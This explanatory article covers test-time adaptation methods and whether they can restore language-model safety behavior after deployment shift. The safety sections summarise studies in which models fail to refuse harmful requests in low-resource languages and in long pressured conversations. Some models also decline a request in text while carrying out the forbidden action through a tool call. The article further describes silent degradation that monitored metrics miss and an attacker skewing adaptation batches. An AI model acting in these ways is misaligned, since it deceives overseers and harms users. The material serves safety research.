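# Test-time adaptation as a way to restore aligned behavior after deployment shift

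## Deployment shift, aligned behavior and test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation is a family of machine-learning methods that change a trained model while it is in use. Developers usually train a model once and then run it unchanged, which works as long as new inputs resemble the training data. When they don't, performance drops, and test-time adaptation tries to recover some of it using signals available at that moment, such as the new inputs, the model's confidence, a second model's score or a user's correction. Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers, to handle fog, sensor noise and similar problems.

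In language models, deployment shift affects behavior as well as accuracy. Developers train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse harmful requests, help with legitimate ones and follow certain preferences, but this training is also less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Test-time adaptation might restore the intended behavior, or it might erode it while all the metrics the operator monitors look normal. The outcome depends partly on how the inputs have changed and partly on how the adaptation method works.

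### Three cases of deployment shift

Deployment shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. Write x for an input, y for the correct output and p(x, y) for how often the pair occurs. For an assistant, x is a request with its context and y is the right kind of response, in the simplest version either "refuse" or "help". The joint distribution factors in two ways:

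p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Researchers name a shift after the factor that moves. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, give the standard definitions.

In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while the distribution of correct responses to each input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a user might ask in Swahili, or halfway through a long coding session, for instructions that the assistant would refuse to give in plain English. The assistant should still refuse, because only the form of the request has changed.

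Label shift changes p(y), the proportions of harmful and legitimate requests, but not what the requests in each group look like. Suppose an assistant wrongly answers 5% of harmful requests. If one request in a thousand is harmful, 100,000 requests produce 5 harmful answers. If users of a hostile forum discover the service and the harmful share rises to one in ten, the same number of requests produces 500, although the assistant is no worse at handling any given harmful request. The sensible way to treat ambiguous requests also changes, because a borderline question now more often comes from someone with bad intent.

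In concept shift, the right response to a request changes. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a real instance. The company used to specify one ideal behavior for all ChatGPT users, then began adding protections for users it knows to be under 18. For example, advice about a risky stunt may be acceptable for an adult but not for a fifteen-year-old. A model trained under the old policy would keep giving the old answer, and the wording of the request would not show that anything was wrong. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, notes that a language model may have to relearn the task from new examples after this kind of shift, since unlabeled inputs cannot reveal a new rule.

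In real deployments, these cases occur together. A new group of users brings different phrasing, a different share of harmful requests and sometimes different rules.

User prompts drift, and models can perform worse as a result. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this with WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts from one period, user group or region. They then tested each model on prompts from a different period, group or region, and compared its answers with those of the same model fine-tuned on data from that second setting. With GPT-4o as the judge, the models trained on the first setting lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the shift was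 between user groups.

That is a large gap, but the 73% doesn't measure how much quality fell, because a slightly worse answer and a terrible one both count as a loss. The judge also compared responses for general quality, so the study shows that ordinary drift lowers quality but not how it affects safety. Answering that question requires other evidence and, first, a decision about what to measure.

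### Aligned behavior as a set of measurements

Aligned behavior is measurable behavior that the developer intended. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that the model carries out, and wrongful refusal is the share of legitimate requests that it refuses. Agreement with stated preferences is the share of responses that match what the developer or user said they wanted, for instance by resembling the answer people preferred from a pair.

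None of these measures is enough alone. A model that refuses every request has the best possible harmful compliance score, zero, but is useless. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, address this with refusal selectivity, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses everything has a selectivity of zero, as does a model that refuses nothing.

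The precaution matters in practice. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of agents working with very long inputs, found that some models refused much more often once their context contained enough padding. The paper tentatively attributes those refusals to something other than safety training, but an operator who tracked only refusals of harmful requests would have recorded an improvement.

Developers divide their own tests the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports separately on single harmful requests, benign requests about sensitive topics, multi-turn conversations, and agents that write code or operate a computer. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests and did about as well as its predecessor in multi-turn conversations, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

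Defining aligned behavior by what a model does leaves out its motives. Two models could get identical scores for different reasons, then behave differently on the untested inputs that deployment shift introduces.

### Safety training under shift

Translation changes the form of a request but not the right response, so it provides a clean test of deployment shift. Aziz, Hanif and Koto gave the same kinds of harmful and harmless prompts to three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) in 23 languages, grouped into three tiers by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web text. They tested 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language and used GPT-4o-mini to label refusals, which agreed with human auditors 92.5% of the time. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten best-represented languages, such as English and Japanese, 78.9% in the middle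 tier, and 43.9% in the six least-represented languages, such as Swahili and Khmer.

Models varied widely around this average. Gemma fell from 94.5% to 70.3%, and Qwen fell from 85.6% to 28.8%. In the lowest tier, the models refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts on average, so they still answered ordinary requests but were less able to treat harmful ones differently. Larger models are not necessarily safer. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian and 92% in Tajik. All of these are small open models from 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

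Aziz and colleagues computed a "harmfulness direction", the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and on harmless prompts, using only the well-represented languages. Scores along this direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the languages where refusal had failed. But the scores were lower in those languages, so fewer harmful prompts reached the range in which the models refuse. In many cases, then, the models still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones but no longer refused the harmful ones. This result is more useful for adaptation, because restoring refusal based on an existing distinction is easier than teaching the distinction from nothing.

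A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still act unsafely on it when given tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, posing each request once in plain chat and twice with software tools available, such as tools for making wire transfers or changing a student's grade. Twenty fixed rules flagged unsafe calls, for example a call whose approval field contained an instruction to skip approval. Among the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, the share that led to an unsafe call under ordinary prompting with tools ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B across five open models.

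Command R looks safest mainly because it seldom used tools. It made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The prompts in the tool condition also named specific tools, so differences between conditions may partly reflect the wording. False alarms are a smaller concern, since the rules fired on at most 3.4% of benign runs for any model.

Some of the loss is easy to recover. Adding a safety reminder to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) cut the failure rate of Gemma 3 27B from 25% to 3%, though that of Qwen3-14B only fell from 63% to 39%. Restoring the internal refusal signal to its level in chat reversed between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool at all.

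Larger models also show this split. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six frontier models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even with a safety reminder in place, the models declined the request in text while attempting the forbidden action through a tool call in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs.

Conversation length is a third source of trouble. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user kept pressing after an initial refusal, and the share of safe responses fell from nearly all in the opening turns to about 45% by depth 11. The effects of persistence and length are hard to separate in that design, and the paper acknowledges that accumulated context may not be the only cause. But OpenAI described the same pattern in ChatGPT conversations with people in distress, who were not trying to defeat its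 safeguards. The assistant might correctly point to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI explained that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company later reported that an updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations. The figure is OpenAI's own, but it suggests that ordinary model updates are an alternative to adaptation during use.

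Every failure in this group is close to covariate shift, because the right response has not changed but the model has stopped giving it. This favors test-time adaptation, since Xiao and Snoek observe that the large majority of its methods address covariate shift.

### Three choices that define a method

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, write learning at test time as a single step:

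φ⁺ = Update(φ; D, F)

φ is the part of the system that the method may rewrite, D is the test inputs, F is any outside feedback (possibly none), and φ⁺ is the rewritten state that the system then uses. To build a working method from this formula, a designer must choose where the signal comes from, what φ contains, and how long to keep φ⁺.

The signal for adaptation can come from the model itself. Entropy minimization, for example, updates a model to make its predictions more confident. Other methods train the model to answer consistently across altered copies of an input, or treat its predictions as if they were correct. A second source is a separate scorer, such as a moderation classifier or a reward model (a model trained to predict which responses people prefer). The third is people, who may label a few examples, correct an answer or press a thumbs-down button. Signals from the model are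 easy to obtain without outside help, but they can reinforce confident mistakes. Niu and colleagues recommend these signals for modest shifts, and external feedback where errors are consequential and the feedback is reliable. Refusing harmful requests surely calls for external feedback, though a learned scorer has its own biases and may also be unreliable on the shifted inputs.

A test-time adaptation method can change as little as a few statistics. Some networks rescale their internal activations by a stored mean and variance, which the method can replace with values from the new data. A method can also change all of the network's weights, a chosen few, or a small added module called an adapter. Other methods leave the network alone and alter the input, by cleaning up an image or adjusting the text that precedes a request, or write to an external memory that the model consults later. Niu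 and colleagues exclude the ordinary build-up of context in a conversation, which affects the next answer without any feedback-driven update.

Methods that change only a model's output are a borderline case of test-time adaptation. For example, an operator might draw several responses and release the one that a judge scores highest, without changing the model. Niu and colleagues classify this as test-time scaling, which means using more computation per answer. It uses the same judges as adaptation to repair the same failures, so anyone deciding how to restore an assistant's behavior would want to compare the two.

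Adaptation is episodic if the system discards it after one input, task or session, and continual if the system keeps it and builds on it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) draws a similar distinction between methods that adapt to each batch of inputs independently and methods that carry over what they learned from earlier batches. An assistant that adapts within one conversation and then reverts cannot pass one user's manipulation on to the next user, but it also has to rediscover every useful correction. With continual adaptation, both the corrections and the mistakes persist. How long an adaptation lasts is independent of how much evidence goes into each update. For example, a method can learn from a single request and keep the result for months.

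Methods also differ in whether the developer prepared the model for adaptation before deployment. In prepared test-time training, the developer adds an auxiliary task to the original training. The correct answers to this task can be computed from the input alone, so the model can later take gradient steps on it without labels. Adaptation of an off-the-shelf model, which Niu and colleagues call fully test-time adaptation, can use only the signals available from the finished model.

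The form of test-time adaptation that requires preparation during training came first. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers both to classify images and to predict how far each had been rotated. Before classifying each test image, they used the rotation task to update the layers shared by both tasks. Their standard version discarded the update after each prediction, while an online version kept it and did even better on most kinds of corrupted image.

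For language assistants, the difference is largely one of access. A developer can build an auxiliary task into training but must find one that helps with refusals. A company that downloads open weights can change them but could not add such a task to the original training. A customer who reaches a model only through its provider's interface usually cannot change the weights or internal statistics, and can work only with the input, the output and an external memory.

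## Adapting a model by its own statistics and confidence

Several families of test-time adaptation need only a trained model and the unlabeled inputs it receives. Researchers usually test them on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two standard image collections altered with 15 types of corruption (noise, blur, fog and so on) at five levels of severity. These tests don't measure refusal, but the mathematics applies to any model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of choices, such as refusing or complying.

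### Replacing stored statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalization layers. Each of these layers takes one channel of the network's activations (the responses of one learned feature detector) and rescales it:

a′ = γ (a − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. During training, the layer computes μ and σ from each batch of images. After training, it uses fixed values estimated from the whole training set, so the prediction for one image doesn't depend on the other images in its batch.

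Deployment shift makes the stored mean and standard deviation wrong. Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on clear photographs, and fog halves every activation and then subtracts 0.5. An activation of 3, which was one standard deviation above the mean, becomes 1. With the stored values, the layer computes (1 − 2)/1 = −1, so later layers receive a weaker response than they should. The foggy batch has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and with those values the layer computes (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1, the same as for a clear photograph. Using the batch's own statistics cancels any corruption that only rescales and offsets a channel, without labels or gradient steps.

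Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this on ImageNet-C. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, rose from 39.2% to 50.7% when the statistics came from all the images with the same corruption. Small batches give noisy estimates, so the researchers also blended the stored mean μₛ with the test batch's mean μₜ:

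μ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μₜ

They blended the variances with the same weights, where n is the number of images in the batch and the stored values count as N images. With blending, batches of eight were enough to reach 48.6%, and with N = 16 even a single image helped. Without stored statistics, the method needed about eight images to match the unadapted model.

The gain also depends on the whole batch having the same shift. When Schneider and colleagues mixed corruption types and severities, the error rate fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Larger networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images were already more robust to the corruptions and gained nothing from adaptation.

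These methods have less to adjust in language models. Transformers, the networks behind current assistants, normally compute normalization statistics separately for each token of text, so they have no stored averages to replace.

### Entropy minimization in Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a learning step. Their method lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the classes:

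H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability of class c and the sum runs over all classes. With ten classes, entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and log 10, about 2.3, when all ten are equally likely.

Each round of Tent has three steps, and the method never uses the stored means and variances:

1. Run a batch of images through the network, computing each layer's μ and σ from that batch, and output the predictions.
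2. Average the entropy of those predictions and compute its gradient with respect to γ and β, the scales and shifts in the normalization layers. These are less than 1% of the model's parameters, and everything else stays frozen.
3. Take one gradient step that lowers the entropy, keep the new γ and β, and move on to the next batch.

The model makes its predictions for each batch before the gradient step, so each update affects only later batches. The choice of which parameters to update also matters, since Wang and colleagues found that updating the whole network never did better than leaving it unchanged.

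Confidence is a plausible signal because it correlates with accuracy. On corrupted images, low-entropy predictions were right more often, and heavier corruption raised entropy. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) gives the usual rationale that many shifts make a model less confident without changing the class it predicts. But raising confidence on those inputs doesn't correct any predictions. Any gain in accuracy has to come from other inputs, which the update affects because it changes parameters that all inputs share.

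When it appeared, Tent set a record on ImageNet-C with an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for replacing the statistics alone. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, the unadapted model got 40.8% of images wrong. Replacing the statistics cut that to 17.3%, and Tent cut it to 14.3%. But Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8% when a model trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers in street photographs. This is unsurprising, since most of the predictions Tent was making more confident were wrong.

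A recent replication also found that most of the gain came from the new statistics. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) covers all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. At the highest severity, accuracy was 56.5% without adaptation, 79.6% with new statistics and 81.4% with Tent, so the entropy step added about two points. Tent did worse than no adaptation in 6 of the 75 conditions. These were mostly mild corruptions that the original model already handled well, and the losses were small, such as 1.14 points under slight brightening. A language model without batch statistics can use only the entropy step.

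### A classifier that refuses or complies

The effect of entropy minimization is easiest to see with two classes. Let a classifier give each request a logit z for complying, so that the probability of complying is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It complies when z is positive and refuses when z is negative. The entropy is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

and the chain rule gives its derivative:

dH/dp = log((1 − p)/p) = −z

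dp/dz = p(1 − p)

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

Now take a harmful request in unusual phrasing that gets z = 0.4. Then p is about 0.60, and the classifier wrongly complies. The derivative is −0.4 × 0.24 = −0.096, so lowering the entropy means raising z. For a gradient step of any size η,

z_new = z + η z p(1 − p) = z (1 + η p(1 − p))

The factor in brackets is always greater than 1, so z moves away from zero and keeps its sign. A step of size 1 raises the probability of complying from 0.60 to 0.62. In a deep network, the update changes the weights rather than z itself, but a small step has the same effect on that input. Minimizing entropy on a single input therefore makes the classifier more confident and never reverses its choice. Wang and colleagues noted that a single prediction has a "trivial solution" in which the top class gets all the probability, so they shared each update across a batch.

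To see how sharing can help, split the logit into two pieces of evidence:

z = u c + v f

Here c is the evidence from a request's content, f is the evidence from its phrasing, and u and v are adjustable scales that both start at 1. The harmful request has c = −1 and f = 1.4, so z is 0.4 as before. Its content favors refusal, but its unusual phrasing outweighs the content.

Suppose this request is in a batch with nine others, some harmful and some legitimate. The other nine have neutral phrasing (f = 0) and clear content (c = −1.5 for the harmful ones and 1.5 for the legitimate ones), so the classifier gets all nine right. A gradient step raises u by η times the batch average of z p(1 − p) c, and v by η times the batch average of z p(1 − p) f.

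- **Content scale u:** Each of the nine clear requests contributes 1.5 × 0.149 × 1.5 = 0.336. The sign is positive for harmful and legitimate requests alike, because z and c always agree. The misjudged request contributes −0.096, and the average over the batch is 0.292.
- **Phrasing scale v:** Only the misjudged request contributes, and the average is 0.013.

One step of size 2 gives u = 1.585 and v = 1.027. The logit of the misjudged request becomes −1.585 + 1.4 × 1.027 = −0.15, and its probability of compliance drops from 0.60 to 0.46, so the classifier now refuses it.

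If the classifier had adapted to that request alone, the same step would have produced u = 0.81 and v = 1.27, and the probability of complying would have risen to 0.72. A batch of ten such requests would have had the same result, since the average of ten identical gradients equals any one of them. So the shared update fixes a mistake when the classifier judges most other inputs in the batch correctly, for reasons that also apply to the misjudged one. If the shift affects nearly every request in the same way, the update reinforces the mistake.

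### Pseudo-labels, augmented copies and forward-only search

Pseudo-labeling trains the model on its own prediction as if it were the correct answer. For the harmful request above, the pseudo-label is "comply". The usual training loss is then −log p, whose derivative with respect to z is −(1 − p), or −0.40. This has the same sign as the entropy gradient but is about four times as large, so pseudo-labeling reinforces an uncertain mistake more strongly than entropy minimization does. Many methods therefore use only predictions above a confidence threshold, which would exclude this request at p = 0.60 but would still let through confident mistakes.

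Filtering inputs can also leave an update with little effect. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested their own version of EATA, which minimizes entropy only on inputs that are not redundant and that the model predicts confidently. Its accuracy differed from that of plain statistics replacement by an average of 0.09 points.

Other methods try to improve the pseudo-labels. Liang and colleagues describe one that averages the features of the inputs predicted to belong to each class, then gives each input the label of the nearest average. This label can differ from the model's original prediction. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* attributes unreliable pseudo-labels to a growing mismatch between an input's features and the classifier's weights. Its method combines the input's closeness to a class with the model's confidence, and it outperformed Tent by 14.52% on ImageNet-C. In language models,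 a majority vote over several sampled answers can supply the pseudo-label.

*MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) gets around the single-input problem by making a batch of altered copies of one image and averaging the model's predictions over them. It takes one gradient step on all the weights to lower the entropy of that average, then classifies the original image. It differs from Tent in averaging the predictions before computing entropy. If one copy gets a 95% probability of "comply" and another gets 5%, each prediction has low entropy, but their average is 50%, which has the highest entropy possible. The update therefore favors agreement among the copies as well as confidence.

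Lowering the entropy of the average prediction across rewordings can reverse a decision. Suppose a model has a 0.60 probability of complying with a harmful request, but only 0.20 for each of three rewordings. The average across all four is 0.30, so lowering its entropy pushes the model toward refusal. For a language model, this would require rewordings that are as harmful as the original request and that the model handles better.

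MEMO cut ResNet-50's error rate on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, from 63.9% to 58.8%. Zhang and colleagues adapted the model to each image independently. In preliminary experiments where they kept the changes from one image to the next, the model tended to end up predicting the same class with full confidence for every input.

*Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* (Niu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) introduces FOA (forward-optimization adaptation), which adapts a model without computing gradients or changing its weights. FOA inserts three learned vectors, called a prompt, before the image in the model's input. For each batch, it tries 28 candidate prompts, scores them, and shifts its search toward the best-scoring ones. The score combines entropy with the distance between the model's current activation statistics and those from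 ordinary images. About 32 unlabeled examples are enough to estimate the statistics for ordinary images. FOA also shifts the final-layer activations toward their ordinary average.

The second part of the score turned out to be essential. When Niu, Miao and colleagues searched for prompts by entropy alone, accuracy fell from 55.5% without adaptation to 44.9%. With the activation statistics included, it reached 65.4%, and the final-layer shift brought it to 66.3%. They compared several methods on the same vision transformer at the highest severity of ImageNet-C:

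| Method | What it tries to lower | What it changes | Accuracy | Seconds for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | Nothing | 55.5% | 119 |
| Tent | Average entropy over a batch | Scales and shifts in normalization layers | 59.6% | 259 |
| MEMO | Entropy of the average prediction over altered copies | All weights, for one input | 57.2% | 40,428 |
| FOA | Entropy and distance from ordinary activations | Input prompt and final-layer activations | 66.3% | 3,386 |

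The averages hide some bad failures. Tent's accuracy on foggy images was 2.3%, while the unadapted model's was 65.7%.

FOA's main drawback is that it needs 28 passes through the model for each input. For models stored at reduced numerical precision, *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a method that needs only two. FOA also requires access to the model's internal activations and inserts vectors that don't correspond to any words, neither of which an ordinary text interface allows.

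### Batch size, order and balance

Early experiments used convenient test streams. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) describes the standard "mild" setting, in which every batch has one type of shift and a random mix of classes. The methods do much worse in "wild" settings, where class proportions change, inputs arrive one at a time, or different shifts are mixed. Requests to an assistant are closer to the wild settings.

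Small batches make the estimated statistics noisy. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests, Tent's accuracy stayed between 83.8% and 85.1% for batch sizes from 32 to 512, but *SPeaR* (2026) reports that several entropy-based methods degrade sharply at a batch size of 4. *CAMA* (2026), a method for models that connect images and text, uses a correction called shrinkage to reduce the noise in small-batch estimates. On CIFAR-10-C, the correction added 0.5 points with batches of 16 and 7 points with batches of 4.

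At a batch size of one, the effect of adaptation depends heavily on the type of normalization. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) ran Tent on ImageNet-R one image at a time. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 with batch normalization fell from 36.2% to 0.6%. A version with group normalization, which computes statistics within each image, rose slightly from 40.8% to 42.2%, while a vision transformer fell from 43.1% to 40.5%. Language models also normalize within each input, so they should avoid the worst of these failures, but the transformer result suggests that the entropy step can still do harm.

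Correlated inputs cause a different problem, which larger batches don't solve. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Batch Size Can Be One* that when one class arrives in a long run, the batch statistics describe that class instead of the shift. Normalization subtracts whatever the inputs in a batch have in common. If every request in a batch is harmful, it also subtracts evidence of harm, so the classifier has less reason to refuse. In the *Adapt in the Wild* tests with imbalanced classes, Tent cut the batch-normalized network's accuracy from 36.2% to 6.6%, while the other two networks improved slightly.

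Newer methods work better. Hwang and colleagues use the classifier's weights to compute a target location for each class before any test data arrive. Their method then adapts only to inputs whose features are already close to the target for their predicted class. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with one image at a time and group normalization, it reached 49.6% accuracy, compared with 24.1% for Tent. Over 100 runs on foggy images in random order, accuracy ended below 5% in every run with Tent, in 33%, 62% and 66% of runs with three newer entropy-based methods, and in none with the new method. Although the new method had the best accuracy in the full test, it still misclassified about half the images, and errors can build up over longer streams.

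Class imbalance can make the entropy step move a prediction the wrong way even when the statistics are sound. If the update changes only a single number b that the classifier adds to every logit, its effect on the earlier harmful request with z = 0.4 depends on the rest of the batch. When the other nine requests are harmful ones that the classifier correctly refuses, each at z = −1.5, two steps of size 2 lower the first request's probability of compliance from 0.60 to 0.41, which fixes the mistake. When the other nine are legitimate requests that the classifier correctly answers, each at z = 1.5, the same two steps raise that probability to 0.78. An attacker who can fill part of a batch could exploit this.

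Ordinary traffic to an assistant looks like the second batch, because most requests are legitimate. Minimizing entropy on that traffic could therefore make the assistant more likely to comply with borderline harmful requests, at least if the updated parameters affect all requests in the same direction. Some methods counter imbalance by adapting to a stored set of inputs with equal numbers from each class. But without labels they have to sort inputs by predicted class, so the harmful request that was misclassified would be stored as a legitimate one.

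## When lowering a label-free loss improves the behavior that matters

Tent lowers entropy, but an operator wants to lower the rate of wrong responses. Entropy is a proxy loss ψ, a quantity that a method can compute without correct answers and that is lowered with the aim of improving the behavior that matters. The task loss ℓ does depend on correct answers. A common choice is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct response. Both losses depend on the same parameters, so a step that lowers ψ also changes ℓ, for better or worse.

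### The gradient condition

Let θ be the parameters that the method may change. One gradient step of size η on the proxy loss gives

θ′ = θ − η ∇ψ

and expanding the task loss around θ gives its value after the step:

ℓ(θ′) ≈ ℓ(θ) − η ⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ + ½ η² ∇ψᵀ H ∇ψ

The inner product ⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ multiplies matching components of the two gradients and sums the results. H is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ. For small η the last term is negligible, so the step lowers the task loss if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative.

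The last term limits the step size. If the curvature of ℓ is at most L in every direction, the step is sure to lower the task loss as long as

η < 2 ⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ / (L ‖∇ψ‖²)

so a weakly aligned proxy calls for smaller steps.

Sun and colleagues proved a version of this condition for smooth, convex losses. Deep networks don't have convex losses, so they also measured the inner product between the gradients of their rotation and image classification losses on 75 test sets. Its correlation with the drop in error was 0.93 when they discarded each update and 0.89 when they kept the updates. Adaptation can also fail when the proxy task is too easy. On a set of video frames, it raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but did nothing for airplanes. Most of the airplane frames had black margins that revealed the rotation, so the model could solve the proxy task without using any features of the airplane.

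*On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures the alignment between entropy and the task loss while running Tent. The measure is the inner product of their gradients divided by ‖∇ℓ‖², and a positive ratio means that lowering entropy also lowers the task loss. On ImageNet-C, the paper also varies how strongly neighboring inputs are correlated.

| Test stream | Alignment ratio | Change in accuracy (points) | Corruptions improved |
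|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.066 | +22.96 | 15 of 15 |
| CIFAR-100-C (100 classes) | 0.705 | +14.13 | 15 of 15 |
| ImageNet-C, uniform | 0.171 | +14.66 | 15 of 15 |
| ImageNet-C, weak correlation | 0.157 | +13.65 | 15 of 15 |
| ImageNet-C, stronger correlation | 0.090 | +3.61 | 12 of 15 |
| ImageNet-C, strongest correlation | −0.028 | −12.65 | 0 of 15 |

In the original Tent paper, Wang and colleagues argued that other proxy tasks need limits because too much progress on them can hurt the main task, but that entropy minimization doesn't need such limits. The last row is a counterexample. The sign of the ratio is more informative than its size, since CIFAR-10-C had the weakest positive alignment and the largest gain. Tent also replaces the normalization statistics, which may explain much of that gain and some of the damage under strong correlation.

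### Two losses at once

An assistant has to do well on more than one loss. Suppose the task loss measures mistakes on legitimate requests, a safety loss measures compliance with harmful ones, and the method can change two parameters. At the current setting, the gradients are:

- **Proxy:** (1, 0.5)
- **Task:** (1, 0)
- **Safety:** (−1, 1)

The inner product of the proxy and task gradients is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, and that of the proxy and safety gradients is 1 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. To first order, a step of size 0.1 lowers the proxy loss by 0.125 and the task loss by 0.1, but raises the safety loss by 0.05. An operator who monitors entropy and helpfulness would see both improve while the assistant became more willing to carry out harmful requests. This is the simplest form of silent degradation, a loss of aligned behavior that does not show up in the metrics monitored during adaptation.

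Smaller steps don't help. If both losses have curvature 1 in every direction, the second-order term adds 0.625η² to each. The task loss then changes by −η + 0.625η², so it falls for any step below 1.6, but the safety loss changes by 0.5η + 0.625η², so it rises at every step size.

Removing the part of the proxy gradient that conflicts with safety leaves (0.75, 0.75). A step in this direction keeps three quarters of the task gain and, to first order, doesn't change the safety loss. However, the operator needs the safety gradient to compute this direction, and computing the safety gradient requires harmful requests with known correct responses. A developer could store such examples before deployment, but the gradient on them may differ from the gradient on harmful requests in a new language or a new kind of conversation.

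The same conflict explains the result for the earlier batch of nine legitimate requests and one misjudged harmful request, where the update could change only b, the number added to every logit. The entropy gradient (−0.21) had the same sign as the task gradient on each legitimate request (−0.18) but the opposite sign to the safety gradient on the harmful one (0.60), so neither raising nor lowering b would improve both task performance and safety.

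### Conjugate pseudo-labels

Entropy aligns with the task loss on many image streams, and Goyal, Sun and colleagues offer an explanation in *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels* (2022). They searched for the best label-free loss by training a small neural network to serve as the loss, using labeled corrupted images to measure the adapted classifier's accuracy. The network could represent many functions, but it learned one that closely matched entropy, with the logits first divided by a constant called the temperature. On CIFAR-10-C, the error rate was 12.35% with the learned loss, 12.32% with the matching entropy formula, and 13.14% with ordinary Tent. The result changed only when they trained the original classifier on squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy loss, in which case the best label-free loss looked like a negative square.

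The pattern follows from the form of the training loss. Let h be the model's logits and y the correct answer, written as a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Cross-entropy and squared error (up to a constant) both have the form

L(h, y) = f(h) − yᵀh

Its gradient with respect to h is ∇f(h) − y. A large network that fits its training data almost perfectly makes this gradient nearly zero, so ∇f(h) ≈ y. In deployment y is unknown, but the model can still compute ∇f(h), which Goyal and colleagues call the conjugate pseudo-label. Substituting it for y gives a loss that needs no labels:

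L_conj(h) = f(h) − ∇f(h)ᵀh

For cross-entropy, f(h) = log Σ exp(hᵢ) and ∇f(h) is the vector of predicted probabilities p. Since log pᵢ = hᵢ − f(h), the conjugate loss is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. For squared error, f(h) = ½‖h‖² and the conjugate loss is −½‖h‖².

Substituting a pseudo-label for the correct label works only if the original parameters are already close to the best ones for the shifted data. Take a harmful request that the two-class classifier correctly refuses, with a logit of −1.5 for complying. The pseudo-label gives "comply" a weight of 0.18, while the correct weight is 0. The true gradient is 0.18 and the entropy gradient is 0.22, so they have the same sign. For a harmful request that the classifier misjudges, with a logit of 0.4, the true gradient is 0.60 but the entropy gradient is −0.096. The signs are now opposite, so the substitution fails on the request that needs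 correcting.

Matching the proxy to the training loss improves accuracy in practice. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier on photographed house numbers with PolyLoss, a variant of cross-entropy, then adapted it to handwritten digits. The error rate was 28.33% without adaptation, 14.28% with entropy minimization and 10.73% with the conjugate loss matched to PolyLoss. Tuning the temperature also helped. On CIFAR-100-C, it cut the error of entropy minimization from 41.15% to 36.10%, which was lower than the error of several newer methods. But they tuned the temperature on labeled images with other corruptions, so the best results were not entirely label-free.

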